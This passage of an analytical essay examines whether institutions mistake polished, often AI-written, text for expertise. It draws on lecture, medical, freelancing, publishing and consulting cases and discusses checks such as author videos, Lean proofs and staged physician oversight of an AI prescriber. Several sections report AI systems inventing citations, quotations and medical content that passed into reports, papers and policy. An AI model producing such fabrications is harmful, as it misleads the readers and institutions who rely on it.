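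Institutions also cannot count on rough prose to make people read more carefully. A 2007 experiment suggested that people solve trick arithmetic problems better when the font is hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty makes them stop and think. Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the results of that experiment with those of 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect (*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, 2015).

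### An actor lectures on game theory

The most famous demonstration that style can pass for substance was a lecture. In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly describe hiring an actor and introducing him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He spoke on mathematical game theory in the education of physicians, about which he knew nothing. The researchers coached him to fill the lecture and the discussion afterwards with invented words, contradictions and non sequiturs, all delivered with warmth and jokes.

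One group heard Dr Fox in person and two others watched a recording. The 55 listeners included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educational administrators. Most of their questionnaire answers were favourable, and one person even claimed to have read his publications. Naftulin and colleagues suggested that a lecturer's style could seduce an audience into believing it had learned something.

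The study couldn't establish that, because it had no comparison group that heard the same nonsense from a dull speaker or a sound lecture from the same actor. The listeners were not game theorists, and they had been told that the speaker had impressive credentials, which were false. Dr Fox also arguably deserved his marks on some of the questions, such as whether he had presented his material in an interesting way. Nobody tested what the listeners had learned or asked them directly whether they had learned anything.

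Later researchers varied the delivery and the content of lectures separately. Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry reviewed these experiments in *Educational Seduction* (1982). Lively delivery had a large effect on students' ratings of the lecturer but a small one on how much they learned, and the reverse was true of the amount of content. These experiments are better evidence than the original lecture, and they give institutions more reason to be wary of relying on ratings.

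In *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original recording to several groups of students. The students gave Dr Fox high ratings, as the first audiences had. They enjoyed the lecture, but when Peer and Babad asked whether they had learned anything from it, they said they hadn't.

The wording of the question therefore matters a great deal. If the furniture company asks its managers whether the warehouse memo is impressive, they will probably say yes, but if it asks how the southern site will handle returns, they may notice that they don't know.

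Separate questions may not be enough when people have a lot to read. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators assess several models' answers over three rounds. The evaluators frequently confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, and they relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. That would be a serious problem for an institution with twice as many polished reports to read as before. But Oliveira and colleagues deliberately changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so either could explain the change in the evaluators' behaviour.

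### Physicians and false abstracts

The stakes are higher for physicians than for students watching a lecture, because a physician who believes a false claim could harm a patient. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research that tested 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each physician read four abstracts written by GPT-5 and said whether they would act on them. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the rest made false claims backed by plausible explanations.

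| | Would act | Would not act |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate abstracts (40 ratings) | 31 | 9 |
| False abstracts (40 ratings) | 23 | 17 |

The likelihood ratio is (31/40) / (23/40), or 1.35. Someone who thought an abstract equally likely to be true or false should raise the estimate from 50% to only 57% after learning that one of these physicians would act on it. A refusal would be a little more informative, since it should lower the estimate to 35%. With so few ratings, the ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85, which corresponds to estimates between 49% and 65%, so the physicians' decisions might carry no information about whether an abstract is true.

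Yesil concludes that polished writing tricked the physicians, but the study can't show this because all the abstracts came from the same model and were about equally polished. To measure the effect of polish, the researchers would have needed a clumsy version of each abstract. The physicians' grammar ratings also count against the conclusion, since the abstracts they would act on scored no better than the ones they rejected (P = .80).

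The 20 physicians in the study gave higher marks for structure, precision and accuracy to the abstracts they would act on. Good structure may have persuaded them, or they may have rated the structure generously because they already believed the claims. The study shows that they were poor at recognising false claims from an abstract alone. But an abstract leaves out most of what a physician would need to check, and a careful human forger might have fooled them just as often.

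*Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent* found a clearer mismatch between ratings and truthfulness. It compared 70 pairs of AI-generated and physician-written texts explaining a treatment to patients. Evaluators who did not know the source rated the AI versions higher, but 19 of the AI texts contained invented material, compared with none of the physicians' texts. The physicians left things out more often, in 14 texts against 6, though that difference could be due to chance.

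Processing fluency is unlikely to explain the ratings, because the AI texts required a slightly higher reading level than the physicians' texts. The evaluators may have liked the completeness of the AI texts, which is a merit in a consent form. A hospital could reasonably prefer the AI versions if somebody first removed the invented information, but it could not have detected that information from the ratings alone.

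### Changing only the manner

Experiments with chatbots come closer to separating manner from content. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. The researchers think conversation weakens the common belief that machines lack a human touch. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* also found that the format of false medical information can change how credible people find it, and that experience with technology did not seem to protect them. However, text can be polished without being chatty, as a consultant's memo usually is.

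Confident wording is closer to what institutions see in professional reports. In an experiment Aalborg University describes, people rated a chatbot's answers as more credible when they sounded confident, and more often chose the chatbot as their main source. But some of the 24 participants became suspicious when it was very assertive and couldn't support its claims, and some found "I'm not sure" more honest. A confident tone may therefore be most persuasive to readers who don't ask for reasons.

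*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested eight versions of a chatbot, varying its attitude, authority and style of reasoning, and measured how much money people donated. The versions differed significantly in how competent they seemed to people, but not in how much people trusted them (p = .06). None of the three features alone had a significant effect on donations at the 5% level. Wording can evidently change how competent a source seems without changing what people do. An institution's decision to hire a consultant or close a warehouse depends even less directly on a first impression, since several people usually have to agree to it.

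### Writers working in a second language

Polish has never been equally good evidence of competence for everyone. On Spence's account, it works as a signal when competent people find it easy to produce, but a brilliant engineer who learned English at 25 may find polished English very hard to write. Tatsuya Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists in eight countries for *The Manifold Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Science* (2023). Non-native speakers reported having papers rejected because of their English about 2.5 times as often as native speakers did. These rejections are self-reported, and a reviewer who complains about the English may also have had trouble with the argument.

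In *Preliminary Evidence of Linguistic Bias in Academic Reviewing* (2020), Stephen Politzer-Ahles and colleagues tried to separate the effect of language from that of scientific content. They gave scholars abstracts in two versions with the same scientific content, one in standard academic English and the other in non-standard but understandable English. The scholars seemed to rate the science lower in the non-standard version, but the result was statistically inconclusive. The German study would have needed this kind of comparison to measure the effect of polish.

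The penalty can arise even if nobody is prejudiced. Suppose that 30% of second-language authors are competent, the same as everyone else, but that without AI only 50% of the competent ones and 10% of the others write polished reports. Of 1,000 such authors, 150 competent ones and 630 others send in unpolished reports, so someone who sends in an unpolished report has a 19% chance of being competent. An institution that applies the general figure of 5% from the earlier calculation underrates these authors by a factor of nearly four, even if that figure is accurate for its authors as a whole.

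AI can remove much of this disadvantage. *The Verification Gap*, on medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, notes that AI tools offer independent researchers in poorer countries faster language editing, and on a larger scale, than they had before. For a journal judging whether a paper's results are sound, this is almost entirely a benefit, because the author's English was never relevant to the results and better English helps reviewers understand them.

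Losing this signal is fairer to people like the engineer, but an institution that is choosing people will choose worse candidates overall unless it finds another way to recognise competence. With the figures in the table, the estimated chance of being competent rises from 5% to 31% for a competent author who used to write badly and now uses AI, and falls from 66% to 31% for a competent author who always wrote well. It also rises from 5% to 31% for the 455 incompetent authors who now have polished reports.

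Some substitutes, such as software that claims to detect AI writing, would bring the old penalty back. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays from an English test for foreign students through seven detectors, which on average wrongly labelled 61% of them as AI-written. Those detectors are now old, but an employer who rejects any application that "sounds like AI" may make similar mistakes without software.

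Accent could have the same effect in interviews. In *Why Don't We Believe Non-Native Speakers?* (2010), Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar had people listen to trivia statements, such as that a giraffe can go longer without water than a camel. Listeners found the statements less believable in a foreign accent, although they knew the speakers were only reading out what the researchers had given them. Souza and Markman found no such effect in *Foreign Accent Does Not Influence Cognitive Judgments* (2013), so it is unclear how much a candidate's accent would count against her.

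## What institutions have done with polished text

Good prose can take in individual readers without any institution making a mistake, since an institution can ask for other evidence and may want the document for reasons that have nothing to do with what it proves. An institution has mistaken fluent text for expertise only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Did its decision turn on the text?
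2. Was the competence that the text suggested missing?
3. Was better evidence available, or could the institution have obtained it at a reasonable cost?

The furniture company mistakes fluent text for expert judgement if it closes the northern warehouse because of the memo from the man who typed four lines, when it could have asked him for the delivery records. If the directors had already decided to close the site and only wanted a memo for the file, the memo didn't persuade them. If an AI agent had read the records and heard from the dispatch manager, the company would have been right to rely on the agent's memo. If the company had no way to learn more before the lease ran out, it took a reasonable risk.

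### Proposals on a freelance website

The best evidence on hiring comes from Freelancer.com, where people post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The site records nearly everything employers see and do there. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analyses about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them.

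Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each one fitted the job. A proposal scored highly if it showed that the freelancer had read the job description and understood the goal. Good English, a professional tone and mentions of relevant skills and experience counted for less. A near-copy of another proposal by the same freelancer got no credit for fit. They also knew how long most freelancers took to apply after opening the job description, which employers could not see.

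Before ChatGPT, the proposals worked much like education in Spence's model. Freelancers who spent longer on a proposal wrote one that fitted the job better and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average application took only about a minute and a half, but employers would pay noticeably more for a freelancer who had put in the effort.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
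|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a freelancer as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None detected |

Proposals written with the website's own AI tool averaged 11.9, and those that freelancers spent less time on scored higher. Employers noticed the change. Before ChatGPT, a score three points higher went with a 30% to 40% better chance of getting the job. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and fell to about 10% once the website introduced its tool in April 2023.

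This is direct evidence that institutions do adjust, at least the small firms and individuals who seem to make up much of this market. Few can have learned from repeated bad hires, because the average employer in the sample posted fewer than two jobs in each period. They may simply have noticed that dozens of applicants now seemed to have read the job description carefully.

Employers may not have adjusted enough, since they still paid a premium for a high score when it no longer seemed to predict good work. But the later results cover only 1,659 hired freelancers. After allowing for reputation, price and country, they are compatible with either no link between score and performance or one about half as strong as before. Employers could have messaged applicants to find out more, but questioning dozens of people about a $100 job would rarely be worth the trouble.

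Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the freelance market from data before ChatGPT, then simulated that market without informative proposals. Freelancers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulated employers don't mistake text for competence. They know they can learn nothing from proposals, so they choose by price and by what the website shows about each freelancer, such as reputation and country. They hire less able people because those visible facts explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, and because abler freelancers tend to have higher costs and so find it harder to compete on price.

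An institution can therefore make worse choices because AI has destroyed a source of information, even if nobody is deceived. The simulated employers are hardly worse off, because they pay about 5% less for the less able people they hire. Freelancers as a group lose about 4% of what they gained from the market. The website's records don't clearly confirm the predicted shift towards hiring on price. The lowest bidder won 24% of awarded jobs before ChatGPT and 16% afterwards, but each job was by then attracting about twice as many applicants, which makes it harder for any one of them to win.

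Employers do not seem to have paid for fluency even before ChatGPT. Galdin and Silbert separated the two parts of the proposal score and found that employers would pay more for proposals that fitted the job, but not detectably more for general qualities such as good English and a professional tone. In this market, AI devalued evidence that the applicant had read the job description.

### Complex writing in scientific papers

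Journals also receive far more text than they can check closely. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers that scientists post online, usually before a journal has accepted them. The researchers measured the writing's complexity by the length of its words and sentences. To identify papers written with AI, they looked for the vocabulary that GPT-3.5 used when asked to rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT. As a measure of quality, they recorded whether papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

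More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak science.

The complex prose doesn't seem to have hidden the weakness from the referees, though. The study measures quality by the journal's or conference's decision. If complex AI prose had impressed referees, the AI-assisted papers with the most complex prose should have done better, not worse. Either the referees noticed weak science despite the prose, or they recognised the prose as AI-written and marked the paper down regardless of the science. The study can't show which, because it has no measure of quality independent of referees.

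The researchers' method of detecting AI may also have contributed to the reversal. They checked only abstracts, and probably missed authors who heavily edit a model's output. The papers they found will include many whose authors pasted in the model's wording, and those authors may have been careless about their experiments too. Long words and sentences are also a poor measure of fluency, since they can make a text harder to read, as Oppenheimer's thesaurus experiment showed.

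Even so, an editor who used to treat complex writing as a hint of quality can no longer rely on it. If she can't tell which papers are AI-assisted, she sees the two opposite patterns mixed together, and they may largely cancel out. She also has more to read. Scientists who began using AI went on to post 36% to 60% more papers than similar scientists who hadn't, depending on the preprint site. Conferences and preprint sites have since changed their rules, partly because of such growth.

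Kusumegi and colleagues fear that busy editors will rely more on an author's reputation and university instead. That would hurt many of the people AI writing tools have helped. The largest increases, of 43% to 89%, were among scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably write in a second language. These results come from the models of 2023 and early 2024, which mostly helped with wording. Agents in late 2026 may also improve a paper's analysis.

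### Invented references in medical journals

Referees may judge a paper's argument well without looking at its references. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and others, 2026), a letter to The Lancet, describes an automated audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

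That is a tenfold increase in about three years, although the audit found nothing wrong with the references of the other 276 papers. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports a total of 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, about 1.4 per affected paper. Topaz said that 18 of one paper's 30 references were fake, and that other papers were already citing some of the fakes.

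The true numbers are probably higher. Practical Neurology notes that the audit left out references without an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and invented references are less likely to have one. This may help explain why Yin's broader search found so many more. The researchers also tested how often the references they flagged were really fake, but not how many fakes they missed. They could not determine what caused the fake references. It might be careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers).

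The journals certainly had access to better evidence, since the audit checked 97 million references automatically. It is less clear that they accepted these papers because of the invented references. A typical affected paper has one or two, which may support a remark in the introduction, and its own results may be sound. Its publication shows that nobody checked the invented references, but not that the editor mistook fluent text for good science.

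The paper with 18 fake references is a stronger candidate for a case of mistaking fluent text for expert judgement. Whoever wrote it can't have read most of the literature it cites, and anyone who knew the subject well should have found more than half the list unfamiliar. But the editor may have accepted the paper for its data and hardly looked at the references.

### Documents that nobody has to believe

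Some documents may go unchecked because nobody needs them to be right. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not they improve the work. One of their examples is econometric analysis, the statistical study of economic data, which can help win investors over to a company's plans even if nobody reads or believes it. If the plans fail, managers can point to the analysis as proof that they acted prudently. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations to avoid inspecting such procedures closely, because an inspection might reveal how little they have to do with the actual work.

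Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a similar argument about auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread rapidly since the 1980s through British public institutions, including hospitals and universities. Power argued that auditors often examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself, so the organisation could pass by producing the right records. These audits reassured ministers and the public, although it was hard to show what they had achieved.

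If Meyer, Rowan and Power are right, an institution that accepts an empty but professional-looking document may not have mistaken it for expert judgement, because it only wanted a document of the right kind from a respectable source. AI would make such documents cheaper and probably more common, without deceiving the institution about what they contain.

The two explanations predict different reactions when somebody finds that a document is unsound. An institution that relied on the contents should reconsider its decision, whereas one that wanted legitimacy or legal cover should mainly want the document repaired. Timing also helps distinguish them, because a text cannot have persuaded anyone to make a decision they had already made. The employers on Freelancer.com do not fit the legitimacy explanation well. Most of them presumably wanted a working program, and they paid less for good proposals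 once these became less informative.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that penalises people on benefits who don't meet their obligations. At the time, according to InnovationAus' *Senate demands release of welfare tech probe*, the department had imposed incorrect penalties, had paused some cancellations of payments, and faced an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Deloitte was to check, among other things, whether the system's computer code matched the law.

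Correspondence that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released shows that the final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, an article by Carolyn Adams that apparently doesn't exist either, and a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, add that the report contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

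Nobody at the department seems to have noticed the problem. Accounting Times credits Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, with finding works falsely attributed to his colleagues. The department learned of the problem on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, when a journalist asked about it.

Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance in a letter that its staff had used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. It said that staff had reviewed the AI's output but missed some errors. Deloitte (2025) later apologised and admitted that staff had not followed the appropriate review processes. The employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors, although Deloitte had implied in its letter that it had done so.

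The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte did so. In December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

The department chose Deloitte before the report existed, so the text mattered only when the department accepted the report and paid the last instalment. That payment depended on a final report of professional quality. Even then, the department probably relied on Deloitte's name at least as much as on its prose, just as the law centre in *Ayinde* relied on its barrister.

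The citations were clearly done incompetently. The released letters list no errors in the analysis of the computer code, so whether that work was competent is unknown. Someone who leaves invented books in the footnotes may still have read the code carefully, but a client who learns that nobody properly checked the footnotes has good reason to ask whether anyone checked the rest.

The department could easily have found better evidence. A library catalogue would have shown that the cited books didn't exist, and the Australian government had been the defendant in the case that the AI summarised badly. If the department took the footnotes as a sign of careful research, it did mistake fluent text for expert judgement in that respect. But the evidence doesn't show that the department was wrong about the review as a whole.

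Some of the department's behaviour fits the legitimacy explanation. It asked Deloitte for corrected documents and a statement to publish with them, and mentioned the risk to both organisations' reputations. Deloitte assured the department that the corrections changed none of the findings, and the department put the new version on its website just before a long weekend. Tadros and Karp count more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes. If Deloitte was right that the findings stayed the same, the findings never depended on those sources, which must have served mainly to make the report look well researched.

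The review as a whole fits that explanation less well. The department wanted to know whether a complicated computer system was working as intended, and it let Deloitte use an AI tool on the code to find out. InnovationAus repeats a press report that the review recommended dismantling the framework, which a department looking only for cover is unlikely to have welcomed.

Other consultancies' reports have had similar problems. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that attached real researchers' names to fake studies. KPMG withdrew its report praising AI, according to *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (The Irish Times, 2026). As with invented cases in court, we can't tell from the known examples how many others have gone unnoticed.

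### Poor AI work in offices

Most office documents will never have a reader like Rudge. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that in September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated memos, reports and emails that look polished but lack substance. In their survey of 1,150 American employees, 40% said they had received some in the previous month.

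BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, and at $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures match if only the 40% of employees who received workslop bear the cost, since applying it to everyone would give $186 × 12 × 10,000, or about $22 million. BetterUp has a commercial interest in the result, and the same page advertises BetterUp's product as a way to turn spending on AI into better performance. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives the size of the September survey as 1,004.

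In *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, the blogger Jason Collins (2025) points out that the survey had no comparison with the poor work people produce without AI, which also takes time to fix. The questions covered bad AI work but not good AI work or the time AI saved, so the results can't show whether AI made anyone less productive overall. He also doubts some of the answers, because a tenth of the respondents said that receiving workslop made a colleague seem more capable and trustworthy.

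A more basic problem is that respondents could report only the workslop they had recognised, so the survey misses cases where institutions mistook text for expertise. A manager who accepted an empty report as good work would not have mentioned it. Many recipients also thought less of the sender, rather than crediting them with competence because of the polished text.

In *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), 53% of respondents admitted sending colleagues poor AI-generated work at least some of the time. Overwork was the main reason they gave. But 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions, and Niederhoffer and colleagues think such encouragement leads people to use it "performatively", to show that they are complying. One executive said their organisation valued quantity and AI use above quality.

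This fits Meyer and Rowan's account better than the idea that institutions mistake fluent text for expert judgement. The employer asks for visible use of AI and gets it, while the employee who sends the document knows it is poor, and often the colleague who receives it does too. However, the explanation relies on what people said about their own workplaces, and two of its three proponents work for BetterUp. Some executives may also believe that more AI-written documents mean more work done. To find out, we would need to know whether they promoted people or cut jobs because of the documents, which the survey results don't show.

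### A health policy and its missing studies

A recent American court case looks most like text produced for legal cover. The US Department of Health and Human Services had changed the rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, cutting tens of millions of dollars from local programmes. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the changes after finding that the policy relied on non-existent studies that AI had apparently invented.

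Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) argues that the invented studies appear exactly where the law required evidence and the department had none. If so, officials had probably chosen the policy before anyone looked for supporting studies, and the text didn't persuade them. But this is a small news outlet's inference about motives. An official could also have asked an AI system what the research showed and believed the answer, which would be a clear case of mistaking fluent text for expert judgement.

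Even if officials only wanted cover, the citations could protect the policy only as long as other people took them for evidence. Similarly, managers who commission the econometric analysis that Meyer and Rowan describe may not believe it, but it won't help them unless investors take it as a sign of careful planning, or at least expect other investors to. Legitimacy can therefore explain why an institution produces or buys text it doesn't believe, but somebody else still has to accept the text without checking it. For the policy's citations, that would have been the court, and the judge did not accept them.

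## Checking competence by means other than the text

The judge in the teenage pregnancy case only had to check whether the cited studies existed. Checking whether a person is competent is harder. Polished reports are now weak evidence of competence, so institutions need evidence that incompetent people still find difficult to produce.

An interview might be an adequate check of competence. In the earlier example of 1,000 authors, 865 now send in polished reports, and only 270 of them are competent. Suppose the institution interviews all 865, and 90% of the competent ones pass but only 20% of the others. Then 243 competent authors and 119 others pass, so an author who passes has a 67% chance of being competent, up from 31% before the interview. The interview would be as informative as polish used to be, but 865 interviews of half an hour each would take more than 430 hours.

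### Authors on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a less demanding version of this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools make it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee worries that, even if these papers are correct, their authors will give talks and then be unable to answer basic questions, at a conference that researchers attend partly to learn from one another.

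STOC 2027 therefore requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper, in which at least one author explains the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk and be visible. STOC has also stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers, and it holds authors responsible for what they submit.

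A video should expose someone who can't say what the main steps of their own proof do, but it is less likely to expose someone who has rehearsed an AI-written script. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow expects that reviewers could easily spot such a script, and that generating the whole video would be too expensive for now. But nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question, and it was questions that exposed Ravindran's students. The video also gives no evidence about co-authors who don't appear in it.

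Some authors will probably have a model explain the proof to them until they can explain it to others. The committee should welcome this, because those authors will then understand the paper. Learning the subject may be the easiest way to pass this test, whereas people could pass without learning anything about it when they were judged on polish.

The public list of STOC submissions showed 1,665 papers. If one of the committee's 99 members watched each paper's 25-minute video, the total would be about 694 hours, or seven hours per member. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits, so a nervous speaker could have an excellent proof rejected. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's statement that it is mainly evaluating the paper.

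Fortnow worries that the videos will disadvantage non-native English speakers and strengthen reviewers' unconscious biases. Reviewers are instructed to ignore production quality, but an accent is harder to ignore. Borowiecki and Law (2026) explain in *Fairness Trade-offs in Expert Evaluation* that such problems have no perfect solution, because some information reveals both how good candidates are and who they are. Hiding it reduces bias but also removes evidence of quality. A spoken explanation reveals both, so the videos involve the same trade-off.

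### Job candidates at the blackboard

A university department may work with a researcher it hires for decades, so it can justify a more thorough check than a conference can. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a proposal by a group of theory faculty. Hiring committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test the candidate's understanding of these works more thoroughly, for example through a "chalk talk" at a blackboard or longer mathematical interviews. Unlike viewers of a STOC video, the people in the room can ask questions.

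Limiting the number of works candidates submit gives committees time to read them, though it doesn't guarantee they will. When Fortnow chaired a department, candidates uploaded a single paper, and he isn't sure somebody always read it. The idea is not new. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says every hiring committee she has served on asked for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders also judge candidates on a small selection. But only one or two of the jobs she applied for used this format.

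Other evidence about candidates is becoming less reliable. Fortnow says writers of recommendation letters already praised candidates as much as they could without lying, and many letters now seem to be AI-generated. Authors often disclose in their papers how they used AI, but he expects them to word these disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees use the disclosures to judge people.

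Even a good chalk talk leaves important questions open. Because the candidate picked the three works, they show the candidate at their best, which is poor evidence of reliability. Someone can also understand a proof perfectly without having found it. That matters little if the department needs a teacher, but a lot if it wants someone who will choose good problems for the next 20 years.

It is also unclear how well a chalk talk predicts later research. Kahneman was confident in his assessments of officer candidates, although those assessments had almost no predictive value. Departments could test the chalk talk by recording their ratings of each one and comparing them with the candidates' work five years later. They would need to pool their results, since one department hires too few people to learn much on its own.

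### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. The paper seemed to her "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She complained that the citations were often irrelevant and that nobody could read it without AI help, so a referee who judged authors by their prose would have rejected it.

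Hardly anyone understood the proof yet, but it came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. Lean checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Neither the author's competence nor the quality of the writing affects the result.

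People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they meant. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this the real issue, rather than bugs in Lean. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem becomes trivial, because any even number n is 1 + (n − 1) and both parts are odd. Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though it doesn't prove the theorem the person intended.

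Such a mistake is easier to find than an error in the proof, since a theorem and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. But finding it takes somebody who knows the subject. Gasarch also mentions researchers who argue that a Lean proof may not correspond to the ordinary written proof it accompanies. Even then, the theorem is true if its formal statement is the intended one, but people who read the written proof may learn a faulty argument.

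Lean can't determine whether a theorem is interesting. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Fortnow predicted that proof checkers would let referees spend less time on correctness and more on whether the work deserved publication. For STOC, Lean and video are complementary checks. Lean can show that a paper is right, but not that its authors understand it. A video can show that understanding, even if the authors have overlooked a mistake.

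Few professions could have an equivalent of Lean. A theorem's truth depends only on the axioms and definitions, all of which the computer has, but the truth of "The southern site can absorb all current functions" depends on a building and on what people do there. A program could check the memo's arithmetic, compare its dates with the lease and confirm that its sources exist. It would still approve a memo that left out the returns, because the memo would not contradict itself.

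These partial checks are still worth doing. They would have caught the invented sources in Deloitte's report and in the Qatar National Bank claim. They take little effort and work equally well on good and bad prose. But a client who sees that a report has passed them may assume that somebody has checked the rest.

### The first 500 patients

Where nobody can check an answer by computer, an institution can watch how a person or system performs over many cases. Utah is doing this with an AI system from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The pilot began in October 2026. It lasts one year and covers only treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

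*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

Suppose the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors. If the AI actually made a mistake with 1% of patients, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be

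0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

so a perfect start would be quite likely even then. The table gives the chance of a perfect record for several error rates.

| True error rate | No errors in 100 patients | No errors in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 5% | Almost 0% |

A perfect record after 100 patients is good evidence against an error rate of 3% or more, but not against 1%. After 500 patients, 1% also becomes implausible. A perfect record over 500 patients is a reasonable standard for acne creams, where most mistakes should do little harm, but not for a treatment that can kill. A system that made a fatal mistake with one patient in 5,000 would have a 90% chance of getting through 500 patients without one.

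The calculation assumes that the physician notices every mistake. If she notices only half, an AI system with a 1% error rate will look like one with a rate of 0.5% and have a 61% chance of an apparently perfect record after 100 patients. She may have no way to see some mistakes. If the AI never asks about an allergy and the patient doesn't mention it, the file will look complete, as the vomiting patient's did before anyone brought up insulin. Patients' results would be a better test than the physician's approval, but acne treatments can take weeks to work and patients may not report back.

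Checking a weekly sample takes little work but is slow to reveal a change. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, and an update to the model raises its error rate from 1% to 3%. The chance that a week's sample contains at least one error would rise from 18% to 46%, so she could easily go several weeks without noticing anything unusual. It would be safer to go back to the first stage after each major update, because the old record is of a different system.

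AI systems are quicker to test than human professionals. A hospital can give a model 500 old cases in an afternoon and repeat them after each update, whereas a newly qualified physician needs months to see as many patients. But somebody has already selected the important facts in old cases, so this can't replace watching the system with real patients. A track record is useful only if cases are similar and frequent, and no consultant can offer the furniture company a record of 500 comparable closures.

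### Limits on submissions

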